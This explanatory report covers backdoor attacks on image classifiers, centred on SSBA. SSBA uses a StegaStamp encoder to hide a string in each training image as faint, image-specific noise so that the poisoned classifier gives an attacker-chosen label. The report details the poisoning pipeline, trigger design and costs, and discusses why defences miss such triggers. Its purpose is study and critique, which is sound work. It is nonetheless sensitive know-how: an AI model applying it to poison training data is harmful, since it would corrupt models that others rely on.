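# Sample-specific invisible backdoors: how an encoder-decoder network gives each image its own trigger, and why such triggers are hard to detect

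## Backdoor attacks on image classifiers and the SSBA proposal

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a type of road sign or a person's name. It learns from training data, a large collection of labeled pictures. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training so that the classifier behaves normally on ordinary pictures but returns a label the attacker chose whenever a picture contains a certain signal, called the trigger. Two research groups described such attacks in 2017. The best-known early versions put the same trigger on every tampered picture, for instance a small square in a corner. SSBA ("sample-specific backdoor attack"), a 2021 method, uses a neural network to compute a separate, faint trigger for each picture.

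Such attacks enter through the training data. People who train classifiers seldom make all their own data, and the collections they use are too large to vet by hand, as Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) point out in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*. Someone who contributes a small part of a collection can therefore add altered images to it, which researchers call data poisoning.

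### From an altered image to a wrong prediction

In one of the first backdoor experiments, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied photographs of stop signs, placed a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on the sign in each copy, and changed the label from "stop sign" to "speed-limit sign". They then added the altered copies to the ordinary photographs in the training set.

Training adjusts the network's internal weights step by step to reduce the average error over all pairs of picture and label, and it treats false pairs exactly like true ones. The altered photograph still shows a red octagon, which the network learns to label "stop sign" from the clean pictures. To get the false label right as well, the network has to rely on something that the clean stop signs lack, and the yellow square appears on all the relabelled copies. The network therefore learns a second rule,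 that a sign with a yellow square is a speed-limit sign. Gu and colleagues saw traces of this rule inside the network, where three groups of neurons in a late layer became active only when the trigger was present.

Networks seem to learn the backdoor rule easily. When Zhao and Wressnegger tracked a network as it trained on poisoned data, its uncertainty fell faster for the poisoned images than for the clean ones.

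The trained network classified about 90% of new pictures of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Its average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it on clean pictures would have had little reason to reject it.

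### The terms and the two main measurements

Here x is a clean image and G(x) is its poisoned version. The trigger is the change to an image that activates the backdoor. The residual, G(x) − x, is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the poisoned image and the clean one. The target label is the class the attacker wants the classifier to assign to triggered images, "speed-limit sign" in the example. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered.

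Researchers judge a backdoor by two figures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target label. Benign accuracy (BA), also called "clean accuracy" or "clean data accuracy", is the model's accuracy on clean test images. Neither figure is enough alone. For example, a broken classifier that assigned every image to the target label would have an ASR of 100% but a low BA.

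Including triggered images from the target class in the test set can inflate the ASR, because classifying them correctly counts as a successful attack. With ten equally common classes, an accurate classifier with no backdoor would reach an ASR of nearly 10%. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) avoids the problem by adding the trigger only to test images from the other classes.

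### The patch and the overlay

The yellow square is a patch trigger, which overwrites a small region and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger, and the network gave the attacker's label on at least 99.91% of the triggered digits. Later papers that test "BadNets" often use a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the same corner. Anyone who looks closely at a poisoned image can see the patch.

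Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, wanted a trigger that people would overlook. Their Blended attack mixes a second picture t into the whole image:

G(x) = (1 − λ)x + λt

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the mix. At λ = 0.1, each pixel is 90% original image and 10% overlay. Chen and colleagues tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise as overlays. The ASR rose with λ, so they suggested a weak mix for the training images, which people might inspect, and a stronger one when using the backdoor. In a face-recognition system with about 600,000 training images, 115 blended images were enough for an ASR above 80%.

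Subtracting x from both sides of the formula gives the residual, λ(t − x). The residual depends on x, so it varies somewhat between images even though the overlay t never changes. Two poisoned images can therefore share a trigger but have different residuals, so varying residuals alone do not make a method sample-specific.

### What SSBA's attacker can and cannot do

Li, Li and colleagues proposed SSBA in *Invisible Backdoor Attack With Sample-Specific Triggers*, which they posted as a preprint in 2020 and presented at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2021. An encoder network hides a short text string in a clean image as faint noise. Because the noise depends on the image, each poisoned image gets its own trigger. The attacker changes the labels of these images to the target label and passes the data to the victim, who trains on it in the usual way. The attacker later runs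 new images through the same encoder to activate the backdoor.

Under the threat model, the attacker has limited powers. They can alter some of the training data, but they neither know nor control the network's structure, the loss function or the training schedule. After training, they can submit any image to the model, but they cannot look inside it or interfere with how it runs. Gu and colleagues assumed a much more powerful attacker, a company that the victim paid to do the training and that could change any part of the process. Chen and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker in one respect, since theirs added new images without seeing the victim's data, whereas Li and colleagues poison images taken from the training set.

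SSBA's contribution was to vary the trigger by image while changing only the training data. Li and colleagues mention a concurrent attack that also had such triggers, but its attacker had to control the training loss as well. Of the 20 attacks that Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) classify in *BackdoorBench*, SSBA is the only one with sample-specific triggers that requires only poisoned data.

The assumption that attackers also control the labels does favour them. However faint the trigger, a reviewer who compares pictures with labels can catch a dog photograph labelled as another class. Clean-label attacks avoid this by leaving the labels correct. The US standards agency NIST (2025) considers them more realistic, though they typically need more poisoned images.

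### Three goals and a claim about earlier attacks

Li and colleagues set their attack three goals:

- Effectiveness: triggered images receive the target label, and accuracy on clean images does not drop significantly.
- Stealthiness: the triggers are hard to notice and the poisoning rate is small.
- Sustainability: the attack still works when the victim uses common defences.

By 2021 several defences could deal with BadNets and Blended. Li and colleagues argued that these defences succeeded mostly because the attacks were sample-agnostic, with the same trigger on every poisoned image. A shared trigger makes many images behave alike, so a defender can search for the common cause. They reasoned that if each image had its own trigger, as in SSBA, there would be no common cause to find.

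Two independent reviews support the premise. NIST's review of the field found that methods which reconstruct triggers or inspect models generally assume a fixed pattern. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most evaluations used simple, visible patches. Defences built and tested on fixed patches might well fail on other kinds of trigger.

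It is harder to show that defences fail against SSBA because its trigger varies between images. In the main experiments, the BadNets and Blended triggers each occupied a 20 × 20 pixel square in the bottom right corner, while SSBA's noise covered the whole image. The "Blended" attack in that comparison was a faint corner patch, unlike the full-image cartoon of Chen and colleagues. SSBA's trigger therefore differed from the other two in the area it covered as well as in whether it varied, and a defence that looks for a compact region could fail because of the area alone.

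### One method, two names, and an unrelated SSBA

Li and colleagues call their method SSBA in their paper and ISSBA, with an "I" for "invisible", in the URL of their code. Wu and colleagues also call it SSBA, while Zhao and Wressnegger call it ISSBA.

Other papers use "SSBA" for something else. *CASSOCK* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses it for "source-specific backdoor attack", in which a trigger works only on images from classes the attacker has picked. For example, a trigger might make a classifier label planes as horses but have no effect on dogs. To do this, the attacker adds planes with the trigger and the label "horse" to the training set, along with dogs that have the trigger and their correct label, so that the network learns to ignore the trigger on dogs. All of these images can carry the same patch. This report uses "SSBA" only for the method of Li and colleagues, in which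 the trigger changes with every image and works on images of any class.

Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, write that SSBA encodes its string with "an autoencoder network", a description that can also mislead. An autoencoder normally compresses an input and then rebuilds it. SSBA's encoder receives the string as well as an image, and its decoder tries to recover the string, not the image.

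### The results of 2021

Li and colleagues tested SSBA on two datasets. The first was a subset of ImageNet, a large database of everyday photographs, with 200 classes and 100,000 training images. The second came from MS-Celeb-1M, a database of celebrity faces, and had 38,000 images of 100 people, with four fifths of the images used for training. The classifier was ResNet-18, a standard network of moderate size. Every attack poisoned 10% of the training images.

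| Training data | ImageNet subset: BA | ImageNet subset: ASR | MS-Celeb-1M: BA | MS-Celeb-1M: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.8% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 0.1% |
| BadNets | 85.9% | 99.7% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Blended | 85.1% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 99.1% |
| SSBA | 85.5% | 99.5% | 96.5% | 100% |

SSBA's triggers worked almost every time, and benign accuracy (BA) stayed within one percentage point of clean training on both datasets. A network can evidently learn a backdoor from noise that differs on every image, which was not obvious beforehand. Against an undefended model, though, SSBA did no better than the white square. Li and colleagues write that SSBA reduced accuracy less than either rival attack on both datasets, but in their results the BadNets model was slightly more accurate on ImageNet.

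The attack worked similarly well in other set-ups. With VGG-16, an older and quite different network, the ASR was 98.6% on the ImageNet subset and 100% on the faces, and three other target labels gave nearly the same figures as the first. A poisoning rate of 10% is high for an attack meant to be stealthy, since it means altering and mislabelling 10,000 pictures in the ImageNet subset. A rate of 2%, or 2,000 pictures, still gave an ASR above 95%.

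These figures date from 2021, before any defender had been able to prepare for SSBA. New defences are now routinely tested against it, and some catch it completely. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, assume the same kind of attacker, a malicious data contributor with no control over training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, their detector found 100% of the SSBA images at a poisoning rate of 5%. Their defender had the advantages of full control over training and 30 trusted clean images per class. The images were also only 32 pixels wide, compared with 224 in the original experiments.

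## How an encoder-decoder network writes a string into an image

SSBA's triggers come from *StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019), a system designed to hide web links in photographs. Phone software could read the link from a printed or displayed photograph, as with a QR code but without the visible squares. Hiding data inside other data is called steganography.

Simple forms of image steganography follow a fixed rule, such as overwriting the last binary digit of each pixel value. StegaStamp instead trains two neural networks together. The encoder takes an image and a message and produces a slightly altered image. The decoder is trained to recover the message from the altered image alone. During this joint training, the networks learn where and how to hide the message's bits. Li and colleagues adopted both networks for SSBA, and most properties of their triggers follow from StegaStamp's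 design.

### From seven characters to 100 bits

The message is a row of 100 bits, each a zero or a one, but only 56 of them carry text. In the code they released, Tancik and colleagues limit the string to seven characters, and the SSBA code of Li and colleagues packs its string in the same way. Take the string "printer":

1. Each letter becomes eight bits. The letter "p" is 01110000 and "r" is 01110010, and the seven letters together give 56 bits.
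2. An error-correcting code computes 40 check bits from those 56, which makes 96.
3. Four zeros at the end bring the total to 100.

If the string is shorter than seven characters, the SSBA code fills it up with spaces first.

The check bits let the software correct decoding errors. StegaStamp can restore the text exactly if its decoder gets more than 95% of the bits right. Shatford and Rusinkiewicz use the same split of 56 and 40 bits in *Sticking Information in Plain Sight*, for printed stickers that blend into the surface behind them. In their example, the decoder read 96% of the bits correctly, which was enough to recover the message.

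The length of 100 bits is a compromise. Tancik and colleagues trained separate models for 50, 100, 150 and 200 bits and found that longer messages left more visible marks. But with error correction, a 50-bit message could encode fewer than a billion different links.

### The path through the encoder

The encoder first turns the row of 100 bits, which has no width or height, into something shaped like an image. A dense layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, converts the bits into 7,500 numbers, which form three 50 × 50 grids. The network then enlarges each grid to 400 × 400, the size of StegaStamp's images. Because each number depends on all 100 bits, no bit has a fixed place in the picture, and the message can spread over the whole image. Tancik and colleagues found that this step helped training converge.

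The message grids then enter the main network together with the image. A colour image has three grids, or channels, one each for red, green and blue, so with the three message grids the network probably receives six channels. Tancik and colleagues write that it receives four, three for the image and one for the message, but they describe three message grids in the same paragraph, and their architecture table lists six input channels, "image + secret". A later layer in the table also supports six. It has 70 channels, of which 32 come from an early layer and 32 from the layer before it, and the remaining six are the original inputs.

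The main network is a U-Net, which shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again. StegaStamp's version halves the image four times, from 400 × 400 to 25 × 25. Each number in the smallest grid summarises a large area of the image, so the network can consider whether a patch belongs to a plain wall or to foliage. Shrinking loses fine detail, so shortcuts carry the sharper grids from the shrinking stages to the enlarging stages of the same size.

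The U-Net outputs three channels, which are the residual. Adding them to the original gives the encoded image:

G(x) = x + E(x, m)

Here x is the image, m is the message, and E(x, m) is the residual the encoder computes. The residual can be positive or negative at each point, so it brightens some pixels and darkens others.

The decoder first estimates how the image has shifted or tilted and straightens it. It then shrinks the straightened image step by step to 100 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each bit. It reads a bit as a one if the bit's number is near 1.

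### How the two networks learn

Both networks start with random weights, so the first residuals carry no readable message and the decoder can only guess. Tancik and colleagues trained them on ordinary photographs paired with random 100-bit messages, and adjusted both networks to reduce one loss:

L = λ_R L_R + λ_P L_P + λ_C L_C + λ_M L_M

Each L measures one kind of fault, and the λ in front of it sets how much that fault counts.

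- L_R grows with the size of the residual. It pulls every pixel back towards its original value.
- L_P uses LPIPS, a measure that compares two images by the responses they cause inside an image-recognition network. It pulls towards changes that people are unlikely to notice.
- L_C comes from a third network, the critic, which learns to tell encoded images from untouched ones. It pulls towards images that the critic cannot tell apart.
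- L_M compares the decoder's 100 numbers with the true bits. It pulls towards a message that the decoder can read.

L_M is a cross-entropy loss, so it is largest for confident mistakes. If the true bit is 1 and the decoder gives that value probability p, the loss is −ln p. This is 0.01 for a confident right answer (p = 0.99), 0.69 for a guess (p = 0.5), and 4.6 for a confident wrong answer (p = 0.01).

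An encoder that left the image unchanged would minimize the first three loss terms, but L_M would stay at chance level because the image would contain no string to decode. Training instead produces an encoder that adds a residual just strong enough for the decoder to recover the string. The weights on the loss terms determine how strong that residual is.

Tancik and colleagues set the weights of the three image terms to zero until the decoder was accurate, then raised them steadily. They report only that this helped the networks converge. The likely reason is that, if the image terms were active from the start, they would penalise the residual before the decoder had learned to read it. The quickest way to lower the loss would be to shrink the residual to nothing, leaving the decoder no signal to learn from. With the image terms switched off, the encoder can write large, obvious patterns until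 the decoder has learned to read them. Raising the weights then forces the encoder to make the patterns progressively fainter.

The encoder also added distracting patterns along the edges of the image, perhaps because they helped the decoder locate the picture. Tancik and colleagues reduced these patterns by penalising changes near the edges more heavily.

### Why one string gives many residuals

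The encoder computes the residual from both the image and the message, but that alone would not make the message look different on each image. If the network only added up weighted inputs, the residual for image x and message m would be Ax + Bm, where A and B are fixed weight matrices. The part that carries the message, Bm, would then be the same on every image, like the cartoon in the Blended attack.

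StegaStamp's encoder avoids this because all but the last of its layers apply a non-linear step, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the message adds 1 to some number inside the network. If the image contributes 2 at that point, the output rises from 2 to 3. If the image contributes −3, the sum is −2 and the output is zero, as it would be without the message. After fourteen such layers, the message's contribution depends heavily on the image.

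The loss also favors using this freedom to hide the message in busy areas. A change of a given size is harder to see in grass or gravel than in a clear sky, so the perceptual term penalizes it less there. Tancik and colleagues observed that their residuals were often very subtle in fine textures but sometimes visible in large smooth regions.

No term in the loss directly rewards making the residuals differ between images. A single decoder has to read the same string from every image, so the residuals for that string must share something the decoder can detect. In StegaStamp, the variation is a by-product of hiding the message well, and it is limited by the need to keep the message readable. A backdoored classifier may be able to detect whatever the decoder uses.

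### Training for print and camera

A photograph of a printed image differs from the original file in almost every pixel. To prepare the networks for this, Tancik and colleagues applied a series of random distortions between the encoder and the decoder during training. Pixel values in the table run from 0 to 1.

| Distortion | What it imitates | Range in training |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective warp | A camera held at an angle | Corners move by up to 40 pixels, a tenth of the image's width |
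| Blur | A moving or badly focused camera | Streaks of 3 to 7 pixels; soft blur with a standard deviation of 1 to 3 pixels |
| Colour changes | Printers, screens and camera settings | Contrast multiplied by 0.5 to 1.5; brightness shifted by up to 0.3; each colour channel shifted by up to 0.1; partial loss of colour |
| Noise | The camera's sensor | Standard deviation of up to 0.2 |
| JPEG compression | Saving the photograph | Quality setting of 50 to 100 |

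The encoder learns from the decoder's mistakes, so information about those mistakes has to travel back through the distortions. This works only if a small change in a pixel leads to a small change in the distorted image. JPEG compression prevents this because it rounds numbers. Both 2.1 and 2.2 become 2, so the encoder cannot learn which was better. Tancik and colleagues therefore replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation. Like the image terms, the distortions started at zero strength. They increased the warp most slowly because training was most sensitive to it.

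For the main test, they hid random messages in 100 ImageNet photographs and made five extra versions of one picture with other messages. They printed each of the 105 images on three printers, displayed it on three screens, and photographed every result with a webcam, a phone and a professional camera. The decoder read 98.7% of the bits correctly on average across the 1,890 photographs, and 95.9% for the worst combination, an office printer and a webcam. The conditions were favourable, with a darkroom, fixed lighting, a tripod and pictures cropped by hand, but the system also worked on hand-held videos shot indoors and outdoors.

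This success comes from the distortions used in training. Tancik and colleagues used one printer and a phone camera to compare four versions of the system that differed only in those distortions. The version trained without any decoded 49% of the bits correctly, about the same as random guessing. Training with colour changes, noise and JPEG compression gave 51%, training with warp and blur gave 89%, and training with all five gave 99%. A network trained without distortions evidently relies on exact pixel positions, and training with all five forces it to use a more robust signal.

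### What SSBA keeps and what it changes

Li and colleagues kept the U-Net encoder, the decoder and the four-part loss. They weighted the residual term at 2.0, the perceptual term at 1.5, the critic term at 0.5 and the message term at 1.5. The terms are on different scales, so their weights do not show the relative importance of the four aims.

The SSBA paper says it followed StegaStamp's settings for the two networks but does not mention the simulated distortions, so it is unclear whether SSBA's residuals would survive printing and photographing as StegaStamp's do. The 98.7% would not settle this even if the distortions were used, because it measures how well a purpose-built decoder reads bits, and a poisoned classifier might react differently to a photographed trigger.

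Li and colleagues reduced the images from StegaStamp's 400 × 400 pixels to 224 × 224, the classifier's input size, but kept the message at 100 bits. This leaves about 500 pixels per bit, compared with 1,600 in StegaStamp. They also trained the encoder on the clean version of the data they were going to poison, whereas StegaStamp was trained on a general photo collection.

The biggest change from StegaStamp to SSBA is the purpose of the string. In StegaStamp, each picture can carry a different link, which is meant to be read back. In SSBA, all the poisoned images carry the same string, which stands for the target label. Li and colleagues write that it can be the label's name, its number or even a random character, and their code uses the letter "a" by default. Nobody ever reads the string, so the decoder isn't needed once the encoder is trained. The 40 check bits, left over from the borrowed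 code, also have no use in the attack.

The decoder is still essential during training. Without L_M, nothing would push the encoder to alter the image. Because the decoder must be able to read the message, every poisoned image contains a detectable signal. The victim's classifier then takes over the decoder's role of detecting that signal, though no one intends it to. It learns the residual because nothing else explains the false labels, just as it learned the yellow square in BadNets. The classifier's task is easier than the decoder's because it only has to detect the signal, not recover 100 separate bits.

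Li and colleagues describe the result as a mapping from the string to the target label. Their experiments support a slightly weaker claim, that the classifier reacts to images in which the encoder has written that string. It might react just as strongly to any other string from the same encoder, if it has learned how the encoder generally alters images. Encoding a different string in the test images would show which is true, but Li and colleagues do not report such a test.

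In tests, the backdoored classifiers' reaction to the trigger hardly depended on the picture underneath. The encoder added triggers to 1,000 photographs from another collection, Microsoft COCO, and to 1,000 images of random noise. The classifiers assigned at least 99.9% of each set to the target label, although they had not been trained on anything like the noise images.

### What the encoder costs

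Training the encoder took 7 hours and 35 minutes on the ImageNet subset and 3 hours and 40 minutes on the celebrity faces. After that, encoding takes 0.2 seconds per image on average, so the 10,000 poisoned images in the main ImageNet experiment would need a little over half an hour. Adding a white square to each image takes practically no time by comparison, but the time SSBA needs is still small for anyone with a suitable computer.

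An attacker can use one trained encoder on several datasets, provided the images have the same size. Li and colleagues poisoned the ImageNet subset with the encoder trained on faces and reached an attack success rate of 99.4%, against 99.5% with the encoder trained on ImageNet itself. On the faces, the ImageNet encoder reached 99.5%, against 100% with the encoder trained on faces. For defenders, such reuse means that unrelated poisoned datasets could carry traces of the same encoder.

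### New targets for the same kind of trigger

Two later attacks kept the StegaStamp-style generator but let the attacker control the model's training. The first, GhostEncoder, targets self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled pictures to turn each image into a list of numbers that describes its content. Other people download the trained network, called a feature extractor, and train a small classifier on its output for their own task.

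SSBA in its original form barely works when the training data is unlabelled. In *GhostEncoder*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023) mixed SSBA images into such data and got an ASR of only 11.62%, close to the 10% expected by chance with ten classes. They attribute this to the missing labels, without which nothing in the data connects the residual with a target class. GhostEncoder's attacker therefore alters a trained feature extractor directly, training it further so that its features for triggered images closely match those for a reference image from the target class. This is meant to leave its features for clean images unchanged.

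Wang and colleagues started from an extractor trained on CIFAR-10, and their results varied greatly with the later task. The attack success rate was 96.57% on STL10, a similar collection of everyday photographs, but 65.19% on traffic signs and 24.41% on house numbers. A clean extractor already sent 20.98% of the triggered house-number images to the target class, so the backdoor added less than four percentage points. Accuracy on clean traffic signs fell from 81.84% to 64.92%, so Wang and colleagues' claim that the attack preserves the model's usefulness holds for STL10 but not for traffic signs.

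Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, also found that SSBA's triggers work less well on feature extractors than on ordinary classifiers, and they offer another explanation. Self-supervised training gives the network many altered copies of each picture, for example with shifted colours, and trains it to extract similar features from all of them. The network thus learns to ignore small changes like a faint trigger. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained extractor cannot acquire a backdoor whose trigger is one of the alterations used in its training. Real extractors are not perfect and SSBA's residual is not exactly such an alteration, so the proof is only suggestive for SSBA. Their direct evidence that triggers overlap with training alterations comes from WaNet, an attack that bends images slightly, not from SSBA.

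The second attack targets finished models inside Android apps. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected 38,387 apps and found 89 deep-learning models in 66 of them. They attacked 11 image classifiers whose categories they could identify, including models that recognise traffic signs, banknotes and pneumonia. Unlike SSBA's attacker, theirs has no access to the original training data and retrains a copy of the model on newly collected pictures, some of them poisoned.

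The average attack success rate over the 11 models was 96.38%, and average accuracy on clean images fell only from 91.22% to 91.15%. DeepPayload, an earlier attack that adds extra parts to the model, had a success rate of 83.88%. Wei and colleagues credit the gain to invisible, sample-specific triggers, but a plain white square reached 95.34% when they used it in the same way. Retraining the model seems to explain most of the advantage over DeepPayload. The invisible trigger adds only about one percentage point, so its benefit would have to be that it is harder to notice.

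These figures measure how the altered models classified test pictures. To harm users, an attacker would also have to get an altered model onto their phones. Wei and colleagues recommend that developers make their models harder to steal by encrypting the models and their lists of categories, masking the weights, or releasing the models only to authorised users.

### A generator without a hidden string

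IsBad works without the string and the decoder. Wang, Xue and colleagues first described it in the preprint *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023), and the journal version appeared as *IsBad* (2025). The method first adds a visible pattern to a picture, for instance by colouring the outlines of its objects. It then restores the picture with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove disturbances from images. The result looks clean to a person, but traces of the pattern remain and serve as the trigger. Because the outlines differ between pictures, the trigger does too.

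When Wang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data, all three patterns they tried had an attack success rate of at least 99.8% on both a 200-class subset of ImageNet and celebrity faces. With 1% poisoned, the rate was still about 94% to 95% on ImageNet and above 99% on the faces. The autoencoder took less than three minutes to train and at most 26 milliseconds per image, far less than SSBA's encoder, although the two teams may have used different hardware.

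Wang and colleagues were most interested in whether the triggers are exclusive, meaning that each one works only on the image it was made for. When they added one image's trigger to another image, the ASR dropped below 2% in every case. They argue that SSBA's triggers often still work after such a swap. They also write in their introduction that SSBA's generator cannot be transferred to a new task, which contradicts a comparison table in their own preprint and Li and colleagues' exchange of encoders.

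The swap test does not show what the classifier has learned. An autoencoder may change every image it restores in a similar way, such as by slightly softening detail. The residual of a softened image depends entirely on that image, and adding it to another image would not soften that one. The trigger would then pass the swap test for exclusiveness even though all the poisoned images shared one simple property that a defender could look for. Sending images through the autoencoder without first adding a pattern would help show whether the classifier responds to the pattern or to the autoencoder's changes, but the 2023 experiments did not include this check.

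## What makes a trigger sample-specific, and what the residuals still share

SSBA takes its name from the claim that every poisoned image has its own trigger, and Li and colleagues turn that claim into a formal definition. Let G be the function that converts a clean image into a poisoned one, and let T(G(x)) stand for the trigger inside the poisoned image G(x). Under Definition 1 of their paper, an attack is sample-specific if and only if

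T(G(x₁)) ≠ T(G(x₂)) for every pair of different images x₁ and x₂

Under this definition, two different images never carry the same trigger, so even one repeated trigger would disqualify an attack. The definition does not say how to identify the trigger in a poisoned image or how different two triggers have to be, and both gaps affect which attacks qualify.

### Two meanings of "trigger"

Li and colleagues cite Blended as an attack that fails the definition. Blended mixes every image with a fixed overlay t, which they treat as the trigger, so T(G(x)) = t for every x. Later, when they move triggers between images, they write a poisoned image as x + T(G(x)), so the trigger there must be the residual, G(x) − x.

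Blended satisfies Definition 1 under only one of the two meanings of "trigger". The residuals of two images, λ(t − x₁) and λ(t − x₂), differ by λ(x₂ − x₁), which is zero only if the images are identical. For example, if λ is 0.1 and the overlay has a brightness of 200 at some pixel, an image with a brightness of 100 there gets a residual of +10, and an image with a brightness of 240 gets −4. So if the trigger is the residual, Blended satisfies Definition 1 for every pair of different images, ignoring the rounding of pixel values. BadNets nearly satisfies it too, because its residual is the white square minus the part of the image it covers. Two images get the same residual only if they match in every pixel under the square.

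If the trigger is instead the fixed ingredient the attacker starts from, like Blended's overlay, then SSBA's trigger is arguably the string. That string is the same for every poisoned image, so SSBA would not be sample-specific by its own definition. To call Blended sample-agnostic and SSBA sample-specific, Li and colleagues need one meaning of "trigger" for Blended and the other for SSBA.

The two attacks differ in degree. Blended's residual splits into λt, which is the same on every image, and −λx, which slightly fades the original. Averaging many of these residuals would reveal the overlay, slightly disturbed by a blurred average of the images. SSBA's encoder is non-linear, so its residuals do not split as neatly. A researcher could measure how similar they are, for instance by correlating them, but Definition 1 does not require this and Li and colleagues report no such figure. An attack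 that stamped the same white square on every image, plus a few stray pixels that differed each time, would also satisfy the definition, even though a defence against shared triggers would still find the square.

### Additive or non-additive

Published descriptions of SSBA also differ on whether its triggers are additive. Li and colleagues call them "invisible additive noises", but in *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues list SSBA among the attacks with non-additive triggers and Blended among those with additive ones. Baoyuan Wu, the benchmark's first author, also co-wrote the SSBA paper, so the difference is unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with the attack.

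Any altered image equals the original plus the difference between the two, so even WaNet, which warps images, is trivially additive. The word is informative only if it describes how the attacker makes the change. SSBA is additive in that sense, because its encoder outputs a separate residual that the attacker then adds to the image. Wu and colleagues do not seem to reserve the word for patterns that exist independently of the image, since their table lists the input-aware dynamic attack as additive, and in that attack a network computes a new pattern for each image.

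### Distinct triggers and exclusive triggers

Triggers can differ from image to image and still be interchangeable. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, a paper that proposes a backdoor detector, require more than Definition 1 does. In their account of sample-specific attacks, triggers must also be exclusive, which they express as a formula:

argmax f(B(x, g(x̂))) = y_bd · 1(x = x̂) + y · 1(x ≠ x̂)

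Here g(x̂) is the trigger that the attacker generates for image x̂, and B(x, g(x̂)) is image x with that trigger in it. The left side is the class that the classifier f scores highest. On the right, y_bd is the target label, y is the correct label of x, and 1(…) equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The classifier should therefore return the target label when the trigger was generated for x, and the correct label when it was generated for a different image.

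Exclusive triggers are always distinct, at least for images outside the target class. If x and x̂ had the same trigger, putting x̂'s trigger on x would produce the same picture as putting x's own trigger on it. The formula would then require two different labels for one picture, which is impossible. Distinct triggers need not be exclusive, because a classifier may react to all of them, whichever image they appear on.

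Definition 1 concerns only the generator, so an attacker can check whether the generator satisfies it before anyone trains a classifier. Exclusiveness depends on what the classifier learned from the poisoned data, and it might differ between two classifiers trained on the same data.

Classifiers often react to more than the exact trigger they saw in training. Wu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with three attacks that use shared triggers. For example, they moved the BadNets patch and changed the strength of the Blended overlay. The altered triggers sometimes still worked, and they tended to work better at higher poisoning rates. The three attacks did not include SSBA, but if the pattern holds for it, a classifier trained at a poisoning rate of 10% would respond to a wider range of triggers than one trained at 1%.

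Ma and colleagues write that SSBA and the input-aware dynamic attack both aim for exclusive triggers. This is true of the input-aware attack, but nothing in SSBA's procedure encourages exclusiveness. The classifier plays no part in training the encoder, and the poisoned training set contains no image with a residual computed for another image, so the classifier is never trained to ignore a residual.

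### An attack that trains for exclusiveness

The concurrent attack that Li and colleagues mention is Nguyen and Tran's input-aware dynamic attack, published in 2020. Its attacker controls the training process as well as the data. The attacker trains a generator, which computes a visible pattern for each image, together with the classifier that will contain the backdoor.

Ma and colleagues reproduced the attack with the original code. During training, an image had a 10% chance of receiving its own trigger and the target label, and another 10% chance of receiving a trigger generated for a different image, with the correct label. A classifier that reacted to every trigger would get the second group wrong. To get both groups right, it must learn whether the trigger belongs to the image. Source-specific attacks use a similar method when they add dog images that contain the trigger and are labeled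 "dog".

Ma and colleagues tested the result on four datasets, including GTSRB (traffic signs) and a 100-person subset of VGGFace (faces). They define cross-trigger accuracy as the accuracy on images carrying another image's trigger.

| Dataset | ASR with own trigger | Cross-trigger accuracy | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 88.6% | 93.9% |
| GTSRB | 99.7% | 96.1% | 99.2% |
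| VGGFace | 98.5% | 82.5% | 89.8% |
| ImageNet subset | 99.5% | 81.3% | 83.5% |

The cross-trigger accuracy ranges from 81.3% to 96.1%, mostly because some datasets are harder to classify than others. The classifier for the ImageNet subset misclassified 16.5% of the clean images, and triggers made for other images lowered its accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points, the smallest loss on the four datasets. The largest loss was 7.3 points, on the faces. The triggers are therefore nearly, but not perfectly, exclusive to their own images on all four datasets.

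### Residuals on the wrong image

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on SSBA, although they had not trained for exclusiveness. They gave each test image the residual of another, chosen at random.

| Dataset | ASR with the image's own residual | ASR with another image's residual |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset | 99.5% | 23.3% |
| MS-Celeb-1M (faces) | 100% | 98.1% |

On the ImageNet subset, most residuals stopped working when moved to another image, but almost one in four still worked. By comparison, a classifier without a backdoor assigned 0.0% of the test images to the target label, and guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5%. On the faces, the residuals were almost fully interchangeable. Ma and colleagues' description of SSBA's triggers as non-reusable is roughly right for the ImageNet subset but wrong for the faces. The ImageNet figure is not directly comparable with a cross-trigger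 accuracy, because Li and colleagues do not say how many of the remaining 76.7% of images the classifier labelled correctly.

Li and colleagues suggest that the residuals transfer between faces because most facial features are similar, but they offer this as a guess and leave it to future work. The way they prepared the data makes it more plausible. They aligned the faces, cropped the images to the centre and resized them, so the eyes and mouths in different pictures are in roughly the same places. An encoder that fits its residual to the local content would then compute similar residuals for different people. Photographs of goldfish, buildings and trucks don't share a common layout.

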